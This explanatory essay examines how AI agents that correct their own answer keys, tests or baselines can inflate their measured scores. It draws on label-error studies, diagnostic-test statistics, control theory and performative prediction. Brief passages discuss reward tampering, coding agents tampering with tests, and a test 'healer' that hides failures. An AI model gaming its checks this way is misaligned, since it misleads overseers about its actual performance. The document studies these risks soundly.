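# Agents that edit the reference data they later use to judge themselves

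## What happens when an agent corrects its own yardstick

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks by running commands, editing files or calling other software. People judge an agent's work by comparing it with stored reference material, such as an answer key, a suite of tests or a record of normal behaviour. In some systems the agent can also change this material, for example by fixing a wrong answer in the key or repairing a broken test. Correct changes make later comparisons more accurate, but if the agent introduces its own mistakes, the comparisons stop revealing them because the reference material now matches them.

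Reference data are any stored baseline, label, note, test or log against which a person or a program later compares an agent's output. A baseline might be a phone network's usual call volume on a weekday evening, which a monitoring agent uses to decide whether tonight's volume is abnormal. A label is the answer a dataset gives for an item. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SelfAware, a 2023 set of test questions that still lists China as the world's most populous country, although the right answer is now India. A log is a record of events, such as a list of every repair the phone network agent tried and whether the alarm stopped, which the agent could consult when the alarm comes back.

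In a self-editing loop, an agent changes its reference data, and the changed data then guides its decisions or sets its score. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (Darbari, Salavati and colleagues, 2026) sketches such a loop in telecommunications. An agent follows a written repair procedure and changes the network's configuration, which shifts the network's measurements. Engineers then retrain the anomaly detector on the shifted measurements. The detector's explanations influence which documents a second agent cites, and those citations enter the collection from which the agents draw their next procedure. When service quality later falls, an alarm on any one part does not identify the part at fault, because several parts have changed in response to one another.

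A loop of this kind does not necessarily do harm. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) classified the loops that arise in automated decision-making and found that they can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce a bias. These include loops in which a system's decisions change the data used to train or validate it, and loops that act through the outside world, such as when a lender's terms affect whether a borrower repays.

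### Why agents get write access

One reason to let agents edit reference data is that the data can contain errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in ten of the most commonly used test sets for images, text and sound. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the estimate was about 6%.

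Harder tests seem to have more errors. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) re-examined two datasets that test whether a model can translate English into formal logic, and found annotation errors in about 42% of the items checked in each. Models scored 11 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected answers. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI auditor to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The auditor reported a major fault in 25.7% of them, counting unclear instructions and unworkable test environments as well as wrong answers. When people checked 56 of its major findings, they judged 73% strictly right and 91% at least partly right.

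Correct data also go out of date. Jiang and colleagues took the questions whose answers change over time from five popular question sets and looked up the current answers. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers were outdated, depending on the set. These shares are approximate because the automated lookup was right only about 90% of the time. On one set, a model lost credit on 24% of the time-sensitive questions because it gave the up-to-date answer.

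Few organisations have the staff to recheck tens of thousands of items by hand. An agent that can read the sources and run the code is an obvious candidate for the job, and it can do it well. ELT-Bench tests whether agents can build data pipelines, which pull data from several sources and reshape it into finished tables. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to investigate 660 columns in which another agent's output did not match the answer key. The investigating agent looked for the cause of each mismatch and tested its diagnosis by querying the source data. A data engineer then reviewed every report. The benchmark was at fault in 33% of the mismatches. The team patched scoring scripts that had rejected equivalent answers and dropped 30 columns whose stated answers could not be reproduced under any reasonable interpretation. With the same agent and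 model, the success rate rose from 22.66% to 32.51%.

Several features of that project limited the risk. The agent proposed diagnoses, and a person ruled on them. It ran its queries against source data it had not written. Where nobody could establish the right answer, the team removed the column rather than use an agent's answer.

Everyday tools often give the agent more freedom. Playwright, a tool for testing web applications, comes with a "healer" agent that replays the steps of a failing test, inspects the page, proposes a patch and runs the test again until it passes or a built-in limit stops the loop. The healer returns either a passing test or, if it concludes that the application itself is broken, a skipped one, so the failure disappears from the results either way. The patched test is better than the old one if a developer has simply renamed a button, but if the button's new behaviour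 is a bug, a patch that accepts it removes the warning.

### Correction and tampering

An agent may also change its reference data in order to score well. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analysed this possibility for agents that learn by maximising a numerical reward. Such an agent may have an incentive to alter the code or output of the program that calculates its reward. If that program is trained on human feedback, the agent may instead influence the feedback.

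A good-faith correction, by contrast, is an edit that the agent is permitted to make and that is meant to make the reference more accurate. Motive is hard to observe, so it is a poor test for distinguishing correction from tampering. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) compared edits made in the same place for the same apparent purpose. Regardless of intent, they classed an edit as tampering if it broke an obligation, such as the duty to record the score actually obtained.

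Some coding agents tamper with their tests and scores. But an agent that meets every obligation can still get the facts wrong, and access rules that stop tampering don't prevent such mistakes when the agent has permission to edit. The two examples below therefore assume the agent acts in good faith.

### One hundred labels

Suppose a dataset has 100 items, each carrying one of two possible labels, and 10 of the labels are wrong. A classifier (a program that assigns labels) gets 20 of the items wrong, so its true accuracy is 80%. Suppose also that its mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the labels. On average the items then divide as follows:

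- On 72 items the label and the classifier are both right.
- On 18 items the label is right and the classifier is wrong.
- On 8 items the label is wrong and the classifier is right.
- On 2 items both are wrong. With only two labels to choose from, they agree.

The classifier matches the label on 74 of the 100 items, so its measured accuracy is 74%, six points below its true accuracy. The 26 disagreements include 8 real label errors that are worth fixing. The effect of correcting the labels depends on who decides whether the classifier or the label is right in each of the 26 cases.

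| Who settles the 26 disagreements | Wrong labels afterwards | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 74% | 80% |
| An outside checker who is always right | 2 | 82% | 80% |
| A coin flip | 15 | 87% | 80% |
| The classifier | 20 | 100% | 80% |

If the classifier overwrites all 26 labels, it fixes 8 and spoils 18. The number of wrong labels doubles to 20, and measured accuracy rises to 100% even though the classifier is no better than before. No disagreements remain to prompt a second look. A flawless new classifier would score 90% against the original labels but only 80% against the overwritten ones, so it would look worse than the current classifier. Across the three ways of editing the labels, the score rises as the labels get worse.

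Medical statisticians met this problem when evaluating new diagnostic tests against older, imperfect ones. In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the FDA, the United States regulator of drugs and medical devices, advises against "discrepant resolution", the practice of retesting only the patients on whom two tests disagree and then revising the results. In its worked example, the new test and the old one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. After a perfect third test settles the 9 disagreements, apparent agreement rises to 99.5%. But the new test was right for only 212 patients, about 96.4%, because both tests were wrong on 7 of the patients where they agreed. Revising only the disagreements can't lower the agreement rate, and the FDA points out that even settling them by coin flip will raise it.

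*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a related fault in medicine called "incorporation bias", which arises when the test under study forms part of the standard used to judge it. This bias leads researchers to overestimate the test's accuracy. The overwritten labels are an extreme case because the classifier has become the whole standard.

The outside checker in the table does far better but still leaves 2 wrong labels, which makes measured accuracy two points too high. Both errors are among the 74 agreements, which nobody checked. The FDA recommends checking at least some of the cases where the two tests agree, but errors this rare take many checks to find. A random check of 20 of the 74 items would miss both slightly more than half the time. In the data-pipeline project, Zanoli and colleagues also audited only mismatches. Their corrections could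 raise the agent's score but not lower it, so the new figure of 32.51% may be somewhat too high even if every correction was sound.

Overwriting the labels helps only if the classifier is more accurate than they are, and the disagreements alone don't show which is more accurate. If the labels had 20 errors and the classifier 10, there would again be 26 disagreements on average. Overwriting would halve the label errors instead of doubling them, but measured accuracy would again go to 100%. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence about the truth that the agent neither produced nor selected.

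In a study by Northcutt and colleagues, an algorithm used a model's predictions to flag suspect labels, and five people judged each flagged item that the team submitted for review. On average across the ten datasets, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, but the share varied widely, and only the reviewers' answers showed where most of the flagged labels were wrong. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the figure was 54 out of 275, so overwriting every flagged label would have replaced 221 labels that the reviewers upheld. For a set of newsgroup posts it was 82 out of 93, so overwriting might have done some good.

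The assumption of independent errors is also optimistic. A classifier trained on data with the same faults as the labels will tend to repeat them, and Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduced systematic label errors more than smaller ones did. In the worst case for the example above, the classifier repeats all 10 label errors and adds 10 of its own. It then disagrees with the labels on only 10 items, and the label is right on all 10. An outside checker who settles these disagreements changes no labels, so all 10 label errors remain and measured accuracy stays at 90%.

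A checker can also fail by being less independent than planned. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) asked 410 people to tag excerpts from community conversations with themes. Some worked unaided, while others saw suggestions from a language model, which they were free to reject. The study then scored the model against the majority view of five people, which it treated as the truth. GPT-4's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and false tags, was 0.47 against the unaided majority and 0.79 against people who had seen its text suggestions. Much of the apparent gain came from changing the yardstick. For example, the number of excerpts tagged with one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. Tagging of this sort is subjective, though, and some suggestions may have improved the human answers.

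### Drift and anchor

The labels changed once, but many agents revise their reference data repeatedly, and small errors can then add up. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how.

Let the reference be a single number, such as the normal level of traffic on a network, and suppose the true value does not change. In each round the agent starts from the current reference and produces an estimate that is always *c* too high. The reference then moves a share *L* of the way towards that estimate. The distance to cover is always *c*, so the change is the same in every round:

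new error = old error + *L* × *c*

With *L* = 0.2 and *c* = 1, the reference drifts upwards by 0.2 a round, so after 100 rounds it is 20 too high. The visible disagreement between the agent's estimate and the reference is still 1, as it was in the first round. An alarm that triggers when the two differ by more than 2 will never go off, even though the estimate is 21 away from the truth after 100 rounds.

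Now add outside information. In each round some independent measurement also pulls the reference back towards the truth by a share *m* of its current error:

new error = old error + *L* × *c* − *m* × old error

The error stops growing when the pull equals the push, which happens at *Lc*/*m*. With *m* = 0.05 that level is 4, and the reference covers half the distance to it in about 14 rounds. A weak anchor is thus enough to turn unlimited drift into a fixed error. Doubling the pull would halve this error, as would halving the agent's bias. Occasional full checks can also limit the error. If someone replaced the reference with a true measurement every 20 rounds, the error would climb to 4 and drop back to zero each time.

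The drift depends on the agent starting from the reference. Suppose instead that the agent judges each case afresh, and its estimate is always *c* above the truth. The reference then moves towards the estimate and stays there, with a constant error of *c*. The visible disagreement between the two shrinks towards zero, as it did with the overwritten labels. An agent that works from its own earlier records is closer to the drifting case, while one that returns to the raw evidence every time is closer to the bounded one.

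The model also assumes that the agent's errors always point the same way. If they were random, with an average of zero and a typical size of 1, they would largely cancel, and after 100 rounds the reference would typically be off by about 2 instead of 20. Consistent bias is therefore the greater danger, and a language model has this bias if it misjudges the same kind of case in the same way each time.

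Something other than the agent has to pull the reference data back toward the truth. In a simulated recommender system, Pagan and colleagues began with records that understated one group's interest in an item. Each round added new, accurate evidence of what the users liked, which reduced the bias to about zero over 50,000 steps. A reviewer who mostly accepts the agent's suggestions would do very little to correct the data, however strict the review procedure looked on paper.

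Setting *L* to zero gives a frozen reference, whose data is fixed at a known date and cannot be changed by the agent. This removes the agent's push entirely, but the data keeps any errors it had on that date and goes out of date. If the true value rises by 0.1 a round, a frozen reference that began correct will be 10 too low after 100 rounds. If outside measurements updated the reference with a pull of 0.05, and the agent still could not change it, it would settle at about 2 too low.

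## A controller that learns about a process while controlling it

In the drift model, the agent's bias was an assumption. In control engineering, the feedback loop itself can cause a bias, even when the controller works as designed and every record is accurate. A controller is a device or program that measures a process and adjusts its input to keep its output near a target, as a thermostat does with a heater. Closed-loop identification means using data recorded while a controller is acting on a process to estimate how the process responds to its input.

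Engineers often have only data recorded while the controller was running. Some processes are unstable without their controller, so nobody can safely switch it off. More often, according to Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), the data come from normal operation, for example in production plants, heating systems and water supply. Some controllers also use the data to retune themselves. *Adaptive Control* (2011), by Landau, Lozano and colleagues, describes a form of adaptive control in which a program estimates how the process behaves while the controller is running and redesigns the controller to suit. An error in the estimate then changes the controller, which affects the data for the next estimate.

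### How feedback biases the estimate

Take a heated room whose log gains one entry an hour, and assume for simplicity that the temperature settles within the hour. Let *y* be the room's departure from its target temperature in degrees, and *u* the change in heater power from its usual level in kilowatts. Everything else that affects the temperature, such as the weather, goes into *v*, the noise. Then:

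*y* = *gu* + *v*

*u* = *r* − *ky*

The engineer wants to know *g*, the number of degrees the room gains per extra kilowatt. The thermostat's strength, *k*, is the number of extra kilowatts it supplies for each degree below target. The last term, *r*, is an outside test signal made up of random changes in power that someone adds to the thermostat's output without regard to the temperature or the weather. Both *r* and *v* average zero.

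Substituting each equation into the other gives the input and output in terms of *r* and *v* alone:

*u* = (*r* − *kv*) / (1 + *gk*)

*y* = (*gr* + *v*) / (1 + *gk*)

The input contains −*kv*, so it is correlated with the noise *v*. In cold weather, *v* is negative, so the thermostat turns the heater up. High power therefore appears in the log alongside cold rooms, and a naive reader could conclude that heaters cool rooms.

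Least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data, has exactly this problem. With a long log, its estimate of *g* approaches the covariance of *u* and *y* divided by the variance of *u*. Since *r* and *v* are independent, the factors of 1 + *gk* cancel and leave:

least-squares estimate = (*g* var(*r*) − *k* var(*v*)) / (var(*r*) + *k*² var(*v*))

If the thermostat is off, *k* is zero and the estimate is *g*, the correct value. If the thermostat is on and there is no test signal, var(*r*) is zero and the estimate is −1/*k*, which doesn't depend on *g*. Every entry in the log then lies on the line *y* = −*u*/*k*, which is the thermostat's rule rearranged, and a longer log only adds points to the same line. The survey *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976; published in Automatica in 1977) gives the equivalent result for processes with memory,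 where methods based on correlations between input and output return the inverse of the feedback.

The table shows the result for *g* = 2, *k* = 0.5 and var(*v*) = 1. It also gives the variance in temperature that each value of *g* leaves unexplained, which is a common measure of how badly a model fits.

| var(*r*) | Least-squares estimate of *g* | Unexplained variance with that estimate | Unexplained variance with the true *g* |
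|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.98 | 1 |

With no test signal, the estimate has the wrong sign but fits the data perfectly, much as the overwritten labels gave the classifier a perfect score. The true value fits worse because it doesn't account for the effect of the weather, so choosing by goodness of fit would select the wrong estimate. A strong test signal reduces the bias, but even at var(*r*) = 10 the estimate stays at 1.90 however long the log becomes.

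Real processes take time to respond, but the bias has the same source. *Estimating Closed-Loop Multiple-Input Single-Output Dynamic Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2026) explains that part of the disturbance is predictable from the measured inputs, so a fit can wrongly count it as an effect of the process.

### Using the test signal as an instrument

The test signal can do more than dilute the noise. Because *r* affects the heater but has no connection with the weather, it can serve as an instrument, a variable that moves the input without being correlated with the noise. The engineer measures how strongly the temperature and the power each vary with *r*:

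cov(*r*, *y*) = *g* var(*r*) / (1 + *gk*)

cov(*r*, *u*) = var(*r*) / (1 + *gk*)

Dividing the first by the second gives *g* exactly, regardless of the thermostat's strength or the test signal's size. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses an injected signal in the same way for processes that respond over many time steps.

These are long-run values. An estimate from a finite log of *N* entries has a random error, typically about (1 + *gk*) × √(var(*v*) / (*N* var(*r*))) if the test signal takes a fresh random value each hour. If the changes in power have a variance of only 0.01 and the log has 10,000 entries, least squares gives about −1.85, while the instrument gives 2 with a typical error of 0.2. A weak test signal therefore makes the instrument's estimate less precise, which more data can correct, but does not bias it.

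Because of the factor 1 + *gk*, a stronger thermostat cancels more of the test signal's effect, which makes *g* harder to estimate. *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (Abdalmoaty and Smith, 2024) shows that estimates for processes with memory are likewise poor at the frequencies where control is good.

Feedback can also make an experiment more informative. In practice, experiments often have to keep the output's variation within a limit, and good control leaves room for a larger test signal within that limit. Gustavsson and colleagues analysed a simple process under such a limit and found that the most informative experiments required feedback, except in a degenerate case. Their rule of thumb is to reduce the output's variation as far as possible with feedback, then add a test signal until the variation reaches the permitted level.

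### When nobody can add a test signal

Most processes respond with a delay, and this sometimes lets an engineer learn about the process without a test signal. Suppose that each hour's temperature depends on the previous hour's temperature and power, plus fresh noise *e*:

next *y* = *a* × *y* + *b* × *u* + *e*

If the thermostat follows *u* = −*ky*, then next *y* = (*a* − *kb*) × *y* + *e*. The data reveal *a* − *kb*, but not *a* and *b* separately. Suppose the true values are *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.8, with *k* = 0.5, so *a* − *kb* = 0.5. A model with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, in which the heater has no effect, gives identical predictions, and so does one with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 2.

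Gustavsson and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that knowing *k* does not help. Knowing *a* from another source would help, and so would changing the thermostat's setting partway through. At *k* = 1, the three models imply combinations of 0.1, 0.5 and −0.5, and the new data would rule out the two wrong ones. Switching between two suitably different controllers is enough for a process with as many inputs as outputs.

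The engineer has to arrange this in advance. Gustavsson and colleagues also show that if the controller is linear, noise-free and unchanging, the engineer cannot tell from the data afterwards whether they were sufficient to identify the process. That depends on the process's true complexity, which the engineer has to know from other sources beforehand.

A controller that retunes itself can work well with a wrong model for the same reason. Suppose a program assumes that *b* is 1, estimates *a* from the latest data, and sets *k* equal to that estimate, which, according to its model, should remove all carry-over from one hour to the next. With the true values above, data gathered at a setting *k* give an estimate for *a* of 0.9 + 0.2*k*. Starting from *k* = 0.5, the program moves to 1.0, then 1.1, then 1.12, and settles at 1.125. This is the best possible setting, since 0.9 − 1.125 × 0.8 = 0,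 but the program's values for *a* and *b* are both wrong, and further data give the same estimate. Someone could discover the mistake only by changing the power by hand and finding that the room warmed by 0.8 degrees per kilowatt in the next hour instead of 1.

Such a program also does not always reach a good setting. If it had assumed that *b* was 0.3 and set *k* by the same logic, each retuning would have missed the right setting by more than the last.

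### Direct, indirect and joint methods

Gustavsson and colleagues divided the methods of closed-loop identification into three groups that textbooks still use. *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999), by Forssell and Ljung, later placed the common methods in a single framework based on prediction error, which means choosing the model that best predicts each output from earlier data. The last column of the table shows the results of applying simple versions of these methods to the room with var(*r*) = 1.

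| Method | What the engineer measures | What else the engineer must know | Estimate of *g* (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Input and output | An accurate description of the noise | 1.2 by plain least squares |
| Indirect | Test signal and output | The controller's exact rule | 2 |
| Joint input-output | Input, output and, in most versions, the test signal | Nothing about the controller in the simple version | 2 |

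In the direct method, the engineer fits a model to the input and output as if there were no feedback. This works if the process has a delay and the noise at each step is independent of earlier noise, because the controller then sets the input before the next noise arrives, and the two are uncorrelated. But some noise, such as the weather's effect on a heated room, persists. A cold spell that made the thermostat turn up the heater an hour ago is still cooling the room now, so the heater's input is correlated with the current noise. To avoid the bias this causes, the model has to describe how the noise persists as well as how the heater affects the room.

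Enqvist's lecture slides, *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, illustrate the point with 10,000 samples from a simulated loop. A model with the right description of the process but too simple a description of the noise gave a biased estimate, while a model that could also represent the noise gave an accurate one from the same data. When the noise description is right and the data are informative, the direct method is the most accurate of the three, and it requires no knowledge of the controller. *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification* (Ljung and Forssell, 1999) examines what determines the size of the error when the noise description is wrong.

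The indirect method treats the whole loop as one system with the test signal as its input. In the room, the temperature rises by *g*/(1 + *gk*) = 1 degree for each kilowatt of test signal. The engineer then uses the thermostat's known *k* of 0.5 to calculate *g* = 1 / (1 − 0.5 × 1) = 2. The method does not need a detailed model of the noise, but it does require knowing the controller. If the engineer believes that *k* is 0.6 when it is 0.5, the estimate of *g* becomes 2.5. Enqvist points out that such errors also occur when a controller reaches its limits, for example when a heater is already at full power.

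In the joint method, the engineer estimates how the input and the output each respond to the test signal, then divides the output's response by the input's. The power rises by 1/(1 + *gk*) = 0.5 kilowatts for each kilowatt of test signal, because the thermostat takes back half of it, and 1 / 0.5 = 2. For the room, this is the same calculation as the one that uses the instrument. Random errors can bring the divisor close to zero and make the ratio very inaccurate. Abdalmoaty and Smith note that this problem affects simple versions of all three methods when they estimate a process one frequency at a time.

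### Nonlinear processes

In the room example, an extra kilowatt always has the same effect. Many processes are nonlinear, so the effect depends on the current state, and the guarantees for the linear case weaken. In *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026) developed an indirect method that uses neural networks. They show that it reduces the bias without eliminating it. When the noise is small, the remaining bias grows with the square of the noise, so halving the noise would cut the bias to about a quarter. Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* that joint methods are computationally demanding, especially with nonlinear controllers, which makes them less of an option here.

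Meroi and colleagues compared direct and indirect versions on a simulated robot that a controller steers towards a target. They scored each model's predictions so that 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. With a weak test signal and no measurement noise, the direct model passed a test under the same controller that had produced its training data, but scored −28 with the controller off. The gap closed with stronger test signals.

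The team then held the test signal constant and increased the noise twentyfold. With the controller off, the direct model's score fell from 82.9 to −7.0 and the indirect model's from 86.7 to 60.9. The direct model's errors also had a correlation of 0.28 with the actual noise, which indicates that it had learned some of the noise as if it were the robot's behaviour.

In another experiment, the process was unstable without its controller. Across 40 training runs, both direct versions always produced models of a stable process. This mistake would be dangerous for anyone deciding whether the controller could be switched off.

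### What plays the part of the test signal for an agent

The comparison with self-edited references is closest when an agent acts on a system and records the results. The phone network agent might use its repair log to decide which repairs work. Because it runs repairs when service is bad, the log associates repairs with bad service, which can make a useful repair look useless or harmful. Random variation in the repairs would play the role of *r*. For example, a rule outside the agent's control could delay a small share of them at random. Comparing delayed repairs with prompt ones would then show what a prompt repair achieves, but the delays would make some faults last longer. If the rule exempted urgent alarms, the delays would depend on the network's condition, and the bias would return unless the comparison left those alarms out.

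The analogy is weaker for labels and answer keys. A test signal provides information about *g* only because the process responds to it and the log records the response. The right answer to a question doesn't change in response to anything, so flipping some labels at random and watching a classifier's score would show how the scoring works, but not which labels were correct. The nearest equivalent is to pick items at random, regardless of the agent's opinion of them, and have an outside checker supply the answers.

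The comparison no longer holds when the agent can rewrite its records. A thermostat changes the heater's power but not the temperature log, so the error is only in the estimate, and a better method can recover *g* from the same log. Suppose an agent estimates *g* at 1.2, decides that the temperature sensor is faulty, and replaces every reading with its own prediction, 1.2 × *u*. The instrumental-variable estimate is then cov(*r*, 1.2*u*) / cov(*r*, *u*), which is 1.2 whatever the true value. If the true value is 2 and the agent moves each reading only halfway towards its prediction, the estimate is 1.6. Using the original temperature readings would change either result, but a stronger test signal or a longer log would not.

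## A predictor retrained on data it has influenced

The thermostat's actions distorted the evidence about the room, but an extra kilowatt always had the same effect. Predictions about people can change the outcome itself. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. A forecast that a patient will be readmitted may prompt follow-up care that prevents the readmission, so the forecast looks wrong in the hospital's records. A forecast that a patient will die may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and when the patient then dies, the records make the forecast look right.

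Performative prediction is the study of models whose predictions change the data that engineers later use to test or retrain them. In a survey titled *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, replied that at least one forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome is bounded and varies continuously with the forecast. Their argument does not show whether repeated correction will find that forecast. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also titled *Performative Prediction*, took up this question for machine learning, where the usual correction is to retrain the model on newer data.

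### An average that depends on its own forecast

Suppose a model makes one prediction, *p*, of the average of the next batch of data, and the average responds to it:

next average = 10 + *e* × *p*

The sensitivity *e* measures how strongly the data respond to the model. After each batch, an engineer retrains the model by setting *p* to the average just observed. The table starts from *p* = 0 and ignores sampling error.

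| *e* | First four predictions | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5 | Settles at 20 |
| 0.9 | 0, 10, 19, 27.1 | Settles at 100 |
| 1 | 0, 10, 20, 30 | Rises by 10 a round |
| 1.1 | 0, 10, 21, 33.1 | Rises ever faster |
| −0.5 | 0, 10, 5, 7.5 | Settles at about 6.7 |
| −1.1 | 0, 10, −1, 11.1 | Swings ever more widely |

With *e* = 0.5, a prediction of 20 produces an average of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so retraining returns the same prediction. A model is at a stable point when retraining it on the data it has induced leaves it unchanged. Here the stable point is 10/(1 − *e*), so there is none at *e* = 1. At *e* = 1.1 it is −100, but retraining moves other predictions away from it.

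The first few rounds at 0.9 and 1.1 look similar, although only the sequence at 0.9 eventually levels off. At 0.9, each retraining covers a tenth of the remaining distance, so the prediction takes 22 rounds to pass 90.

### Why retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result for models with many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They call the data *e*-sensitive if moving the parameters by a distance *d* moves the data's distribution by at most *e* × *d*. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance the data points would have to travel to turn one into the other.

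Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss, a numerical penalty for error. Two properties of the loss determine how far retraining moves the model:

- **Strong convexity, γ.** The loss is bowl-shaped, and its slope changes by at least γ for each unit the parameters move. A larger γ means a steeper bowl, whose lowest point is harder to shift.
- **Smoothness, β.** Moving a data point by one unit changes the slope at any given parameters by at most β. Their theorem also uses β to limit how fast the slope changes as the parameters move.

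Retraining converges to a single stable point if *e* is less than γ/β. To see why, take two models a distance *d* apart, A and B:

1. The data they induce differ by at most *e* × *d*.
2. The slope of the average loss at any given parameters therefore differs by at most β × *e* × *d* between the two sets of data.
3. Retraining on B's data stops where the slope is zero. On A's data, the slope at that same place is at most β × *e* × *d*.
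4. On A's data, the slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the lowest point, so the lowest point is at most β × *e* × *d*/γ away.

Each retraining multiplies the gap between any two models by at most *e*β/γ. If this factor is below 1, the gap shrinks every time, and the Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one stable point.

For the squared error (*y* − *p*)², the slope is 2(*p* − *y*). It changes by 2 for each unit of either *p* or *y*, so γ and β are both 2 and the threshold is 1, as in the table. Perdomo and colleagues used the same example, with 1 in place of 10, to prove that no higher threshold works in every case. They also showed that the loss must be bowl-shaped, because with a straight-line loss, retraining can flip between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the data respond.

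Retraining can converge even when the theoretical condition for convergence isn't met. In a simulation based on 18,357 credit records, Perdomo and colleagues let borrowers adjust details such as their number of open credit lines in response to the lender's model. Retraining converged within a few rounds when borrowers' sensitivity to the model was small, and failed to converge when it was large. Only one of the sensitivities they tried, 0.01, was below the theoretical threshold for convergence, so some of the runs that converged were above it.

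*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee disappears if any of the three assumptions fails. This matters for agents because the loss of a large neural network is not bowl-shaped in its parameters. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026), which discusses agents that produce their own training data and evaluators, points out that breaking a theorem's assumptions removes the guarantee but does not prove the opposite. Sengupta's design freezes the underlying language model and changes only the instructions and software around it, partly so that engineers can measure how far each update moves the agent. They would still have to find out how strongly the data respond to each update.

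### Agreement with the data is not truth

If the data record real outcomes, a stable prediction of 20 is accurate, because the average really is 20, even though the prediction helped to make it so. An agent that edits its reference data can change the record without changing the world. With *e* = 0.5, the equation above fits two quite different situations:

- The true average is 10, and a software fault adds half the current prediction to every stored value. Retraining settles at 20, twice the true value.
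- The true average is 20, and an agent "corrects" every stored value by moving it halfway to its prediction. The stored average is 10 + 0.5*p*, and retraining settles at 20, which is right.

The stored averages are the same in every round, so an engineer could not use them to tell a software fault from harmless smoothing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out more generally that data collected at a stable point cannot refute the model, and compare such points to echo chambers.

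Smoothing is harmless only if the predictions are unbiased. If an agent moves each stored value a share *e* of the way to its prediction, and retraining always puts that prediction *c* above the stored average, the prediction settles *c*/(1 − *e*) above the truth, or 10*c* when *e* = 0.9. The visible gap between the prediction and the stored average stays at *c*, as in the drift model.

### Stable and optimal points

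An optimal point is a model with the lowest possible average loss on the data it induces. In the running example, it is also the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two can differ, using a coin that becomes more biased as the model's forecasts become more confident. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2*q* for half the coins and 0.3 − 0.2*q* for the rest, and the model forecasts 0.5 + *q* and 0.5 − *q* respectively. The stable value of *q* is 0.25. The model then forecasts 75% for the first group, and 75% of those coins land heads. The optimal value is about 0.33. The model then forecasts 83% for the first group, but only 77% of those coins land heads. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because the exaggerated forecasts have made the coins more predictable.

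Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second way of reducing loss "steering" and distinguish it from learning. Either can produce a low loss on data the model has influenced, so an optimal model need not be truthful.

The gap can be much larger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges to the worst possible model. In a simplified version, the model is a single number *p*, the data value is *z* = 0.75*p*, and the loss is *p*²/2 − *pz*, where lower is better. Retraining sets *p* equal to the observed *z*. Starting from *p* = 8, the data value is 6 and the loss is −16. Retraining changes *p* to 6, which improves the loss on the existing data to −18. But once the new model is in use, the data value drops to 4.5 and the loss rises to −9.

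In every later round, the model again appears to improve before deployment, then gets worse by a larger amount after it. Retraining converges to *p* = 0, where the loss is 0, the highest of any model. If *p* can range from −10 to 10, the best models are at the two ends, with a loss of −25, and a wider range can make the gap arbitrarily large. The sensitivity of 0.75 is below the threshold of 1, so the convergence theorem applies. Miller and colleagues show that in this example retraining converges to the worst point whenever *e* is between half the threshold and the threshold.

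Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between stable and optimal points is at most proportional to *e*, the strength of the predictor's influence on the data, if the loss is strongly convex and changes at a limited rate with the data. In Miller and colleagues' example, however, this limit is loose enough to allow a distance of half the permitted range.

### When the data remember earlier models

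So far, each batch has depended only on the current model. A stored reference usually also contains the effects of earlier ones. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new data depend on both the current model and the previous data. With 10 in place of their 1, one of their examples becomes:

next average = 10 + *e* × previous average + *e* × *p*

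Retraining sets the prediction *p* to the previous average, so the old data count twice and the next average is 10 + 2*e* × *p*. At *e* = 0.4, the prediction settles at 50, compared with about 17 without memory. At *e* = 0.6, it grows without limit, whereas without memory it would settle at 25. For squared error, memory lowers the convergence threshold from *e* = 1 to *e* = 1/2.

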